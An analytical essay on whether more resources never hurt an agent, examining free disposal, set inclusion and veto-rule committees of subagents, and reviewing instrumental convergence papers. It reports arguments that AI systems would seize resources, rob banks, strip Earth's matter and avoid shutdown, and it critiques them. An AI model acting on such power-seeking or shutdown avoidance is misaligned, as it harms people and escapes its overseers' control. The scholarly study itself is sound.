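# When more resources never hurt: free disposal, monotonicity and agreement among subagents

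## The claim that more resources never hurt

Economists call a person's preferences monotone when having more of a good is never worse than having less. They often defend this assumption by pointing to free disposal, the ability to get rid of a thing at no cost. Somebody with too many apples can throw the extra ones away. People who write about artificial intelligence use the same idea to argue that machines with quite different goals should all end up gathering energy, matter, money and computing power, because extra resources can do no harm and might help. If more never hurts, taking more also looks like the one proposal that every part of an agent with conflicting preferences can accept, whether the agent is a quarrelling household or a person torn between two careers.

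### The informal argument

*A Prince, a Pauper, Power, Panama*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, opens with the thought that "Being rich and powerful almost never works against you". It argues this through *The Prince and the Pauper*, Mark Twain's novel about two boys who swap clothes and lives. The prince can put on rags whenever he likes, but the pauper can put on the robes only because the prince lets him. Similarly, someone with wealth and power can always leave them behind and live in the woods, while getting from the woods to wealth and power is the whole story of civilization. The post concludes that an agent would want power pretty much regardless of its goals.

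A resource is anything an agent can hold and use to widen what it can do, such as savings, a spare room, a free afternoon or a map. An agent's feasible set is all the outcomes it can bring about with the resources it holds. A cook with flour, water and salt can make flatbread. If the cook gets some yeast, a risen loaf joins the feasible set, and flatbread stays in it because the cook can leave the yeast out. If the new set contains everything in the old one, and the agent picks the best outcome it can reach, the agent can't do worse with the extra resource.

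In Twain's novel, the prince can't get back into his own palace once he is in rags, which roughly fits the asymmetry. But the pauper can't easily give up the prince's position either. When he tells the court that he isn't the prince, they conclude that he has gone mad, so he holds a kingdom's resources with no simple way to hand them back. A novel can't refute the argument, but the argument relies on the factual premise that "you can always leave it all behind", which is false for some princes.

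### From "almost all goals" to "never"

The argument entered the AI safety literature through the researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is the drive to acquire resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy available to do work) and matter. He argues in a single sentence that, for almost all goals, having more of these lets a system pursue the goal more fully.

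Omohundro's running example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it develops the subgoals of getting both. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks, so it has reason to do those things too. It also has reason to get resources early, so that it can use them for longer and keep others from using them. Omohundro's general premise, though, is only that more resources "usually" make better outcomes achievable.

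The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His thesis is that some things raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Such things are convergent instrumental goals. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. His counterexample, filing a tax return, is also an everyday example of a convergent instrumental goal. Hardly anybody has a drive to do it, but it serves most of the goals people have, since the trouble from not filing would get in the way of them.

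Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to acquire more than the computing power needed to run its own mind. People accumulate wealth largely for status, friends and influence, so such an agent might be expected to stop at a modest level, but he thought this expectation entirely unwarranted. With mature technology, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including faster thinking, backup systems and defences. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to compute better ways of running the planet and to guard it.

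The most extreme case, given in a footnote, is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less than the one before, but an agent that maximizes expected utility would keep checking, and keep acquiring the means to check, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. Bostrom added the condition that there be "no relevant cost to the agent" of doing so.

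The flat version of the claim came a few years later. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model in which an agent's resources determine which actions it can take, and proved theorems about when the agent will strip resources from places it doesn't care about. Their notion of a resource is broad enough to cover technology and the prerequisites of space travel. Before the proofs they put the reasoning in plain words: since resources can only lead to more freedom of action, "they are never detrimental". (They also described the model as a simple one, and claimed to have vindicated Omohundro and Bostrom only insofar as such models apply to reality.)

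Omohundro and Bostrom held that more resources help with most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made a different claim, that more resources are "never detrimental" to any goal, and that they help whenever the agent's best strategy includes an action it couldn't take without them. Acquiring resources is then weakly dominant, meaning that it is at least as good as declining them for every goal considered, and better for some. Similarly, someone who gets cash instead of a bookshop voucher of the same value loses nothing if they were going to spend it all on books anyway, and gains otherwise.

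The claim about resources concerns dominance over goals. It holds the offer fixed and varies what the agent wants. Decision theory textbooks usually use "dominant" for dominance over states of the world, where the goal is fixed and the circumstances vary. For a commuter who wants only to arrive on time, leaving at seven is at least as good as leaving at eight whatever the traffic, and better if the roads are jammed. This doesn't show that leaving at seven is better for someone who wants to sleep. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style article, also considers many goals when it sets up the wider thesis, starting from a large set of utility functions (rules that assign a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is) rather than a single one.

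The claim that more resources never hurt may not hold for every goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and classes it as a pathological case. Yet owning a full warehouse doesn't make that AI worse off if it never opens it. An agent that wants to own as little as possible, however, is worse off until it can give the warehouse away.

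Whether agents would actually seek resources is a separate dispute. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis on an imagined agent with randomly selected desires, and concluded that we should give no better than even odds that it would make choices that promote resource acquisition. One reader raised an objection that seems serious: his models contain no action comparable to gathering resources now in order to use them later. But even if Gallow is right, weak dominance could survive, because it allows for indifference. An agent that is indifferent to an offer may turn it down half the time, even though accepting it would do no harm.

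### Having, getting and keeping

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish the value of having a resource from what it takes to get it and what it takes to keep it. The three are easy to tell apart with a horse. Someone who buys a horse can ride it, but has to pay the seller and then keep paying for hay, a stable and the vet, whether or not anyone rides. Someone who inherits a horse pays nothing to get it but may still be ruined by the upkeep.

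"Never detrimental" is a claim about having resources. It most closely resembles a standard result about information, which Bostrom reports in another footnote. Formal models measure the value of a piece of information by comparing the best decisions an agent could make with and without it. This value can be zero, if the information would never change a decision, but it can't be negative. Bostrom added that the models rest on idealizations that often fail in the real world, such as the assumptions that knowledge matters only as a means and that other agents can't see into the mind of the agent who has it.

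Bostrom's discussion of resource acquisition, by contrast, is largely about what it takes to get resources. He expected the cost of reaching resources in space to fall radically as technology matures. Once an agent can build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves, it can colonize a large part of the observable universe with a single successful launch, so even marginal gains are worth collecting. He also noted that agents without cheap ways to acquire resources may often find expansion isn't worthwhile. A late starter may find that its competitors have already taken everything within reach.

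Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that because resources are never detrimental, an agent will take any action that increases its pool of resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason to avoid that action. This doesn't follow in general, since a resource can be harmless to have and still take more effort to get than it's worth. Their formal results are more careful and deal with actions that return at least the resources they use, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, adds the missing condition that an agent will strip a region it doesn't care about only if the resources are worth more to it than the effort of extracting them.

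The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that abundant resources elsewhere give a machine no reason to leave the Earth's unused. To answer them, Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth as well would use more resources than it yields. They found that implausible, since a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and on average holds around 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Their reply works if the agent is powerful enough to collect these resources with little effort. They make a similar point about trade, arguing that cooperating with humans is the better option only while the machine isn't much stronger than humanity as a whole.

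Keeping gets the least attention of the three. In the 2016 model, resources that the agent sets aside are still there at the next step, and keeping them uses nothing up. Bostrom did notice the cost of keeping, or holding cost, in the case of knowledge and intelligence, which take up storage and processing as well as the effort of acquiring them. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. The larva has already grown that brain, so it saves on upkeep rather than on acquisition.

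### Why a committee needs the strong version

A single agent can also contain different goals. A subagent is a part of a larger agent that has its own goal and a say in what the whole does. For example, one part of a person may want to get up at six while another wants to keep sleeping. A committee is an agent modelled as several subagents that decide together, an approach developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. A household with a joint bank account is an everyday example, since the bank treats it as one customer. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro remarked that irrational behaviour by such an agent often comes from a conflict between parts that are each locally rational.

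Omohundro's argument doesn't describe committees of subagents, though. His rational system divides its resources among its subsystems until an extra unit would add the same expected utility wherever it went. That only makes sense if the system has a single utility function. In a committee each subagent has its own, so the members need some other way to decide.

One option is the veto rule, under which the committee makes a change only if the change leaves no subagent worse off by its own goal. Flatmates follow this rule when they change the thermostat only if nobody minds. The rule protects everybody, but it also blocks many changes. If one flatmate wants a piano in the living room and another wants quiet, they don't buy the piano.

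Suppose an aunt leaves the flatmates a thousand pounds. They can put the money in a drawer and carry on with their default plan, which is what they would do if they acquired nothing new. If the informal argument is right, nobody has grounds to veto accepting the money, even if they disagree about what it is for. And if the claim held for every goal, the same would be true of any committee. Subagents who agreed on nothing else would all consent to acquiring resources, so a mind too divided to do much else would still accumulate them.

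Claims about what is "usually" true, or true for "almost all goals", are too weak for this purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that acquisition is harmless for 95 goals in every 100. There is then a 95 percent chance that a single agent with a randomly chosen goal has no reason to refuse. For a committee of ten subagents with independently chosen goals, the chance that none of them objects is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, and it is lower for larger committees. Under a veto rule one objection blocks the acquisition, so the difference between "almost never" and "never" matters much more here than it did for the chess robot.

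Bostrom's remarks on technology suggest where the exceptions might come from. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected their skills to lose value may have had good reasons to oppose the looms. Bostrom argued that whether a technology counts as an improvement depends on whose values are used to judge it. Each subagent in a committee judges by its own values and so may reach a different answer.

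The claim that more resources never hurt, whatever the goal, depends on four conditions. First, disposal must be free in the strong sense that getting rid of the resource takes no time, effort or other resources and restores exactly the situation before the agent acquired it. Second, holding the resource without using it must not change the surroundings or how other agents behave. Third, keeping the resource and comparing the options it opens up must also take no time, effort or other resources. Fourth, the agent must be able to ignore bad options, so that a longer menu (the options put before it at one decision) never leads it to pick something worse than it would have picked from a shorter one.

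## Why the claim holds under ideal conditions

The mathematical core of the claim takes only a few lines to prove. Let A be an agent's feasible set without a certain resource and B its feasible set with it. Suppose that A ⊆ B, meaning that every outcome in A is also in B. Now take any utility function u, and let a be the outcome in A that scores highest. Because a is also in B, the best outcome in B can't score lower than a does:

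max of u over B ≥ max of u over A

The proof assumes nothing specific about u, so it applies to both the chess robot and the agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. The two sides are equal if the best outcome in B was already in A. For example, a cook who likes flatbread best is neither better nor worse off with the yeast.

The converse also holds. If any utility function counts as a goal, a change is harmless for every goal only if it removes no outcome. Suppose B lacks one outcome x that A contains. Some utility function gives x a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0, and an agent with that goal loses by moving from A to B, however many new outcomes B contains. For example, a cook who trades their only jar of salt for a professional oven can make a hundred new dishes, but is worse off if all they wanted was salted flatbread.

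The proof assumes that A ⊆ B and draws a conclusion about the best member of B. Applying it to real resources requires two more assumptions. The first, the inclusion step, is that more resources give the agent a feasible set that contains the old one. The second, the choice step, is that the agent picks the best member of whatever set it has.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the same inequality for policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. They require that the environment and the objective stay fixed, and that the old policies keep their values and remain available at no extra cost. Their first warning bears on the inclusion step. Acquiring resources in practice may change the environment, use up time or provoke responses, and whoever assesses the acquisition has to count those effects. Their second warning bears on the choice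 step. The inequality concerns the best attainable value, so it does not show whether a trained AI system would use its new options well.

The four conditions at the end of the previous section fall into the same two steps. Free disposal, the absence of side effects and the absence of upkeep belong to the inclusion step, because they keep the old outcomes within reach. An agent that has to pay for storage, for example, can no longer reach the outcomes in which it spends that money on something else. The ability to ignore bad options belongs to the choice step.

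The attention needed to consider extra options can undermine either step. Suppose a restaurant adds forty dishes to a menu of ten. A diner who reads the whole menu can no longer have soup at one o'clock, because reading delays it until ten past, so an old outcome is lost. A diner who orders without reading the menu still has every old outcome available, but may not pick the best one.

### Strong and weak disposal

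Strong free disposal alone establishes the inclusion step, provided nobody observes the disposal. After acquiring the resource, the agent can immediately get rid of it. The agent is then back in its earlier situation, from which it can reach everything in A, so everything in A is also in B.

Upkeep and side effects don't matter here, because the agent can dispose of the resource immediately. An heir who can get rid of an inherited horse at once never has to pay for its hay. Disposal also has to be unobserved, because other people's beliefs are part of the situation. If the heir's cousins learn that the heir turned down the horse, they may treat the heir differently from then on.

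Hardly any real resource is like this. More often, disposal is free only in a weak sense. The heir can give the horse away without paying anything, but it takes a week and the village hears about it. During that week the horse eats hay and may damage the neighbour's hedge. Weak disposal gives the inclusion step only if holding the resource in the meantime has no cost or other effect.

Flatmates who leave an aunt's thousand pounds in a drawer still have the money, so they rely only on its needing no upkeep and having no side effects while it sits there. The informal argument therefore has two versions, and people switch between them. In the first, the agent can always leave its wealth behind, which requires strong disposal. In the second, it can always leave its wealth unused, which requires that unused things need no upkeep and have no side effects.

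Neither version helps with the choice step. Plenty of people keep an impulse purchase that they could return for a full refund.

It's easy to confuse free disposal with monotone preferences. But free disposal is a fact about what an agent can do, whereas monotone preferences are a fact about what it wants. Suppose, for illustration, that a man likes having up to three apples and finds any more a nuisance:

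| Apples delivered | His score if he must keep them all | His score if he can throw some away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 |

His preferences over apples he has to keep aren't monotone, because his score falls after the third. But if he can throw apples away, his preferences over deliveries are monotone, because he never has to end up with more than three. Free disposal makes preferences over deliveries monotone in this way whatever the preferences over holdings are. A stamp collector who always wants one more stamp has monotone preferences even without free disposal.

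A claim that covers every goal has to hold for the stamp collector, the man with the apples, and the agent from the previous section that wants to own as little as possible. For the last two, whether it holds depends on whether they can freely dispose of what they don't want.

### A universe made of regions

The conditions are easy to see in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model because they wrote out all of its rules. They divide a universe into regions, each with a state at every time step. At each step, the agent allots part of its pool of resources to each region, and what it allots determines which actions it can take there. The action it takes and the region's current state determine the region's next state and the resources the region returns. The agent's next pool is everything the regions return plus everything it didn't allot. Halting needs no resources, so the agent always has an available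 action.

The agent scores the final state of each region after the last step and adds up the scores. It follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total.

Imagine a universe with two regions, a forest and a town, and an agent that cares only about the town. An action in the forest is null if it brings in no new resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for the forest a cheap lunch if every action in it returns at least the resources it used and some action brings in something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

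The paper's solar panel example doesn't quite fit this definition. A panel that takes a year to return the energy used to install it leaves the pool smaller for that year, and the agent might need that energy in town before then. The definition excludes such cases because it requires every action to return at least as much as it uses.

Lemma 1 starts with a plan that takes only null actions in the forest. The agent adds a cheap lunch there, using only resources that the plan left idle or had already allotted to the forest. According to the lemma, the new plan is feasible and, for an agent indifferent to the forest, has the same total score as the old one. Since the cheap lunch always returns what it uses, the pool at each step contains everything it would have contained under the old plan. The agent can therefore take the same actions in town, and the town ends up in the same state. This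 argument repeats the set-inclusion proof at each time step.

Theorem 1 follows because if the old plan was optimal, the new one is too, so at least one optimal plan brings in resources from the forest. This is weaker than it sounds, because leaving the forest alone may also be optimal. With a free lunch, the result holds whatever the agent wants for the town, since a plan that needs no resources can't interfere with any other plan.

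Theorem 2 adds the case in which the agent gains. If resources from a cheap lunch in the forest would let the agent do strictly better in town than it could without them, every optimal plan takes some non-null action in the forest.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the forest, but only up to a limit. Suppose the best and worst states of the forest differ by 5 points on the agent's scale, and the agent can score at most 40 in town without the forest's resources. If a cheap lunch would let it reach 46 in town, every optimal plan takes resources from the forest, because the 6-point gain is more than the agent could lose there. If it could only reach 44, the theorem does not apply.

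Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy model, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disorder). At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

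If one region has zero weight, and the other regions begin with at least as many 0s between them as that region has bits, every optimal plan burns all of the zero-weight region's bits or all but one. Suppose two bits there are still unburned. If a 0 remains in another region, the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains, the agent must have burned a bit in another region, and it would have done better to burn these two instead, one for the energy and the other to make the spared bit a 1.

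A positive weight partly protects the 1s in a region, but the agent may still burn a 1 in a low-weight region to make a 1 in a higher-weight one. It burns 0s first if it can, since they are worth nothing to it as they are. Whatever the weights, it leaves at most one 0 in the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people living in such a region, with their own ideas about how the bits should be arranged, would probably be disappointed.

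Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, found this plausible but not very surprising. He writes that he doesn't care about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. The model doesn't determine how much an agent will care about a region, since the weights come from outside, presumably from whoever designs the agent. If the designers gave the human region a large weight, the same theorems would describe an agent that carries resources into it. Thorstad is right that the theorems can't settle what an AI system would do to people. They do support the narrower claim that spare resources won't hinder the agent in the model, and the important question is which assumptions make that claim true.

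### Where the model contains the conditions

The rule for the next pool builds in the upkeep condition by carrying idle resources over with nothing deducted. The same rule makes disposal unnecessary, because an agent with a larger pool can allot exactly what it would have allotted from a smaller one and leave the rest idle.

Unused resources have no side effects because a region's next state depends only on its current state and on what the agent does there. For example, a warehouse full of unused axes can't make the townspeople nervous. Regions affect one another only by adding resources to the pool or using them up.

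The utility function also depends only on the states of the regions, not on the pool itself. The model therefore can't represent an agent that wants to own as little as possible, and that goal causes the most trouble for the claim.

The choice step follows from the definition of the agent, which takes an exact maximum over all feasible plans. Comparing the plans takes none of the time steps in which it acts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes the agent more or less omniscient, and that no realistic system could do it. They think a less perfect system would also strip a region of its resources if it could work out how, but they don't claim that the model can predict when it would start. The agent also stands outside its universe, so representing computing power as a resource would require a special rule, such as letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it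 acquires some.

The model doesn't have strong free disposal, because a burned bit stays disordered for good and in general nothing guarantees that the agent can restore a region to its earlier state. Lemma 1 avoids this problem by assuming that the agent is indifferent to the region it takes resources from. The agent may lose the outcomes in which the forest still stands, but it has others that it likes just as much. If the agent were a committee, this assumption would help only if every subagent were indifferent to the forest, since any subagent that valued the forest would have a reason to object.

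### More options, and more in every direction

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) seeks a result that doesn't depend on regions, pools or any other special features of the environment. He represents a situation as a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice by the agent and each chance event, and ends in final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every final outcome. The set of lotteries the agent can choose from serves as the feasible set.

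In Tarsney's first sense of power, inclusion, one situation gives an agent at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other offers. It gives strictly more if it also offers at least one the other lacks.

He then considers an agent that maximizes the expected value of a randomly generated utility function. He makes only weak assumptions about how the function is generated: the process favours no outcome in advance, gives every region of the space of utility functions some probability, and almost never produces an agent that likes all outcomes equally. Proposition 1 is that such an agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power in the inclusion sense, and strictly more likely if the power is strictly greater.

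The first half is the set-inclusion proof with lotteries in place of outcomes. For the second half, Tarsney needs to show that some agents benefit from a new lottery. An agent can choose between strategies at random, so its set of lotteries is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A plane can therefore separate the set from any lottery outside it. This plane corresponds to a utility function that ranks the new lottery above all the old ones. Small changes to that function don't alter the ranking, so agents with a range of goals benefit from the new lottery, and none with other goals are worse off.

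Even so, many agents may be indifferent. Tarsney's second, more demanding sense of power, interiority, removes this indifference. It requires the old set of lotteries to lie entirely inside the new one without touching its edge, so the agent's options expand in every direction.

Suppose a raffle gives equal chances of a bicycle, a guitar and a tent, and extra money lets the ticket holder shift a few percentage points of probability from any prize to any other. They can then move probability to their favorite prize from one they like less. Everyone gains from this except people who like all three prizes equally. Proposition 2 generalizes the example. With probability 1, an agent with a random utility function chooses the situation that gives it more power in this sense.

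The set of options can't always expand in every direction. Someone who can already get the guitar for certain can't make it any more likely, so that option always lies on the edge of the set. The interiority relation therefore never holds when the agent could already guarantee itself a particular outcome.

Tarsney points out that these results also bear on which risks agents will take to gain resources. If a move expands an agent's lotteries in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad result to make the move. If the move merely adds some lotteries, an agent may or may not accept such a risk. So inclusion is enough to show that having a resource does no harm, but only interiority guarantees a gain that could make up for what the agent gives up to get it.

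Money, energy and computing power might expand an agent's options in every direction, because they help with whatever it tries to do. But Tarsney concedes that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". He finds survival a somewhat easier case. A living agent can usually do nothing, just as a dead one does, so staying alive keeps the lottery that results from doing nothing available and normally adds others.

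### Free information

The best-known result of this kind is Good's theorem, which I. J. Good published in 1966 and Bostrom reported in a footnote. According to the theorem, free information never has negative value, at least for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Tarsney shows how this follows from inclusion. Whatever an agent learns, it can still take the action it would have taken without the information, so every lottery it could have had without the information is still available.

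Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the chance of rain is 30 percent. Taking it gives her a score of 6 in any weather. Leaving it gives her 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, for an expected score of 7, so she leaves it. With a perfect forecast, she would take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones, raising her expected score to 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8. If the forecast is worthless, she can ignore it and still expect 7.

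Information is hard to dispose of, but the theorem assumes only that she can act as if she hadn't heard the forecast, not that she can forget it.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, has an example of an agent that can't. Sia wants nothing but paperclips. A predictor that is never wrong gave her 100 of them in advance if it foresaw that she would hand one back at the end, and otherwise gave her none. Sia will hear which prediction it made unless she pays 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. When she has to choose, she picks whatever she would be most glad to learn that she had chosen. (Philosophers call this evidential decision theory.)

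If Sia knows the prediction, she won't hand back a paperclip, because doing so would just leave her with one fewer. The predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. If she doesn't know the prediction, she will hand one back, because doing so would be good news: it would mean that she had received the 100 paperclips. Sia foresees this, so she pays 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, even though the information is free. She ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips.

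An agent that could hold itself to a plan would do better. It would keep the 90, listen to the prediction, hand back one paperclip regardless and finish with 99. Sia has the same options, but she can't trust herself to follow through. The example is far-fetched, since it needs an infallible predictor that rewards her for what she is going to do, but it shows that the choice step can fail for an agent that makes no mistakes at any decision. Tarsney's framework excludes such cases by treating the probabilities in the tree as given, so nobody in it responds to predictions about the agent.

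### The birthday candle objection

Gallow also doubts that results like these are interesting. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then it's useful, because an ability with no costs can't be a disadvantage. But cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, and nobody should conclude from this that superintelligent machines will be "birthday-candle-wielding, Macarena-dancing robots". If "power" means having more options, he thinks more is not clearly better, since extra options take time to consider and may make other people resentful.

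Tarsney quotes the objection and concedes that his first two propositions are elementary, but he gives two replies. First, agents may or will take risks for power, depending on which of his senses is meant, so the results go beyond which of two free gifts an agent would accept. Second, inclusion and interiority plausibly cover more specific goals that people have called convergent instrumental goals, such as survival and information. He adds that his own relations, unlike Gallow's "power", don't depend on the agent's ends.

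Gallow seems right about inclusion. A box of candles in a drawer passes that test as easily as a thousand pounds does, if neither costs anything to keep or bothers anyone. Money differs from candles in how many goals it helps with. To capture that difference we need something closer to interiority, and Tarsney admits to idealizing there.

For a committee with a veto rule, though, it doesn't matter much that the result is trivial. The flatmates want to know whether anybody has grounds to refuse a gift, not what a superintelligence will want. The result tells them that nobody does, which is useful even though the same is true of free candles. It is harder to know whether the gift is really free, and they can't learn that from the definition of "cost-free".

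Tarsney accepts that real agents will seldom if ever face two situations that inclusion or interiority can rank, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. He thinks the results may still be useful approximations, just as Good's theorem is informative although information is almost never literally free. But an approximation is less useful to the committee, since a subagent that wanted one of the few lost outcomes can still use its veto.

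### From every goal to most goals

When neither of two situations includes the other, ranking them by power requires a looser measure than inclusion. Tarsney proved that no such measure can rank all situations and still predict which of two an agent with random goals is more likely to choose, unless we know more about where the goals come from.

Tarsney's proof uses two situations, which are easiest to follow with three outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other two. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds one outcome terrible (a score of 0) and the other two fine (a score of 1) can expect 1 in the first situation and 4/5 in the second. An agent that finds one outcome wonderful (1) and the other two worthless (0) can expect 1/2 in the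 first and 3/5 in the second. Tarsney calls the former agent easy to please and the latter hard to please. They want different kinds of power, so a committee with one of each would disagree about which situation is better.

He concludes that the theory will often be uninformative about agents whose goals we don't know, except perhaps when they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

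Other researchers have proved theorems only about most goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known one in 2021. They count one situation as offering at least as many options as another if it contains a copy of the other's options, even if the outcomes are different. Roughly, a room with three doors offers more options than a room with two, wherever the doors lead. They then swap the rewards among the outcomes in every possible way, and show that at least as many of the resulting goals favour the situation with more options as favour the other.

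Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises this way of counting. One of Turner's conclusions is that agents tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a dead end with a single option. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. Dreamland has more options than anywhere else, so by the same theorem most goals should favour going there and staying. If agents would go, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of options is poor evidence of what agents want.

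He also objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on those it would have if somebody had shuffled them. Even if most ways of rearranging a kind person's values would make them a thief, that doesn't mean the person nearly became one.

Neither objection affects the set-inclusion proof. Dreamland contains copies of the outcomes found elsewhere but not the outcomes themselves, so an agent that enters it gives up everything available outside. The proof covers every goal, so it doesn't depend on how likely each goal is. Turner and colleagues dropped strict inclusion, so their theorem applies to many more situations but no longer guarantees that nobody loses.

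### What counts as the same outcome

The inclusion step also assumes that "accepted the money and then got rid of it" is the same outcome as "never had the money", since otherwise the old outcome would no longer be available. Gallow distinguishes between small-world decisions, in which different choices can lead to the same outcome, and grand-world decisions, in which the description of an outcome includes the choice that led to it. In a grand-world decision, the feasible sets after accepting and after declining have no outcomes in common, so neither contains the other.

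Gallow notes that many formal studies of instrumental convergence, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, assume small worlds. He thinks grand worlds are better for predicting what a superintelligence would do, since the real world is a grand world and the agent may care about its actions as well as their results.

Even the strongest kind of disposal can't change the past, so whether discarding a resource is as good as never receiving it depends on the goal. Somebody who cares only about how things end up will see no difference between declining money and discarding it without a trace. But a judge who accepts a bribe may still wish she had never accepted it, even if she sends it back the same minute with no witnesses.

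Tarsney discusses a related case, an agent averse to seeking power as such. He says that if agents can have aversions of any strength, no goal is certain to attract all of them. He expects the weaker results to still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it.

Thorstad, for example, says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Robbing a bank would make many outcomes possible, but it would rule out every outcome in which he has never robbed one. If he were a committee of subagents, a single subagent that cared about those lost outcomes would be enough to veto the plan.

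## From individual preference to unanimous agreement

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Decision theorists usually assume that agents have no such gaps. But somebody with a mushroom pizza may refuse to swap it for anchovy, and also refuse the opposite swap when they have anchovy, even if you add a penny each time. An indifferent person would take the penny and make either swap.

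Wentworth built his committee model to describe such agents. He argued that if their preferences never run in a circle, no series of trades they accept can leave them with the same pizza and less money. He also argued that a committee with a veto rule can reproduce any such preferences over a finite list of options.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell describe two people, David and John, who have to share a pizza. Others offer them a series of different pizzas, and they swap only if they both agree.

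| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If John and David have a mushroom pizza and somebody offers anchovy, John objects. If they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni, David objects. But both are happy to swap mushroom for pepperoni. No single utility function fits these choices. If refusing to swap in either direction meant that two pizzas had the same score, mushroom would tie with anchovy and anchovy with pepperoni. Mushroom would then tie with pepperoni, but they both prefer pepperoni.

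The model describes how an agent behaves, so it doesn't imply that the agent has separate parts inside it. Wentworth was originally thinking about financial markets, and argued that a market can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function of its own.

*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) describes something similar in individuals. A person maximizes utility under constraints that depend on what they already have, which produces status quo bias, a tendency to stick with the present arrangement. In a committee, the constraint comes from the vetoes, which rule out every option that some subagent ranks below the default plan.

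Wentworth no longer thinks that such committees are stable. He and Lorell now argue that the subagents would do better by signing contracts that fill the gaps in their joint preferences. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, which he calls the myopic veto rule. An agent that follows this rule turns down any trade that lowers the value of one of its utility functions. Whoever is right, the rule is a good test of the claim about resources, because if more resources never hurt, no subagent should ever want to veto them.

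### The unanimity result

A plot of land is harder for a subagent to judge than a pizza, because the land's value to the subagent depends on what the committee will do with it. Wentworth and Lorell run into a version of this problem with pizza. If many vegetarians nearby will trade sausage pizza for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth more to David and John than its place in the table suggests. They propose replacing each subagent's utility for an option with the value the subagent can expect to eventually get from it.

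So a subagent that is asked to approve a resource has to predict how the committee will choose between plans afterwards. Suppose that the default plan is protected, meaning that the committee carries on with it unless every subagent consents to something else. We can then prove a unanimity result: an acquisition leaves no subagent worse off if

- the default plan stays available, with the same outcome as before
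- the committee can leave the default plan only by unanimous consent
- no subagent consents to a plan that is worse by its own goal.

To prove this, let u be any subagent's utility function, d the default plan, and p the plan the committee follows after the acquisition. If the committee keeps the default plan, then p = d, so u(p) = u(d). If it switches, the subagent must have consented, so u(p) ≥ u(d). In both cases u(p) ≥ u(d), so every subagent does at least as well as before.

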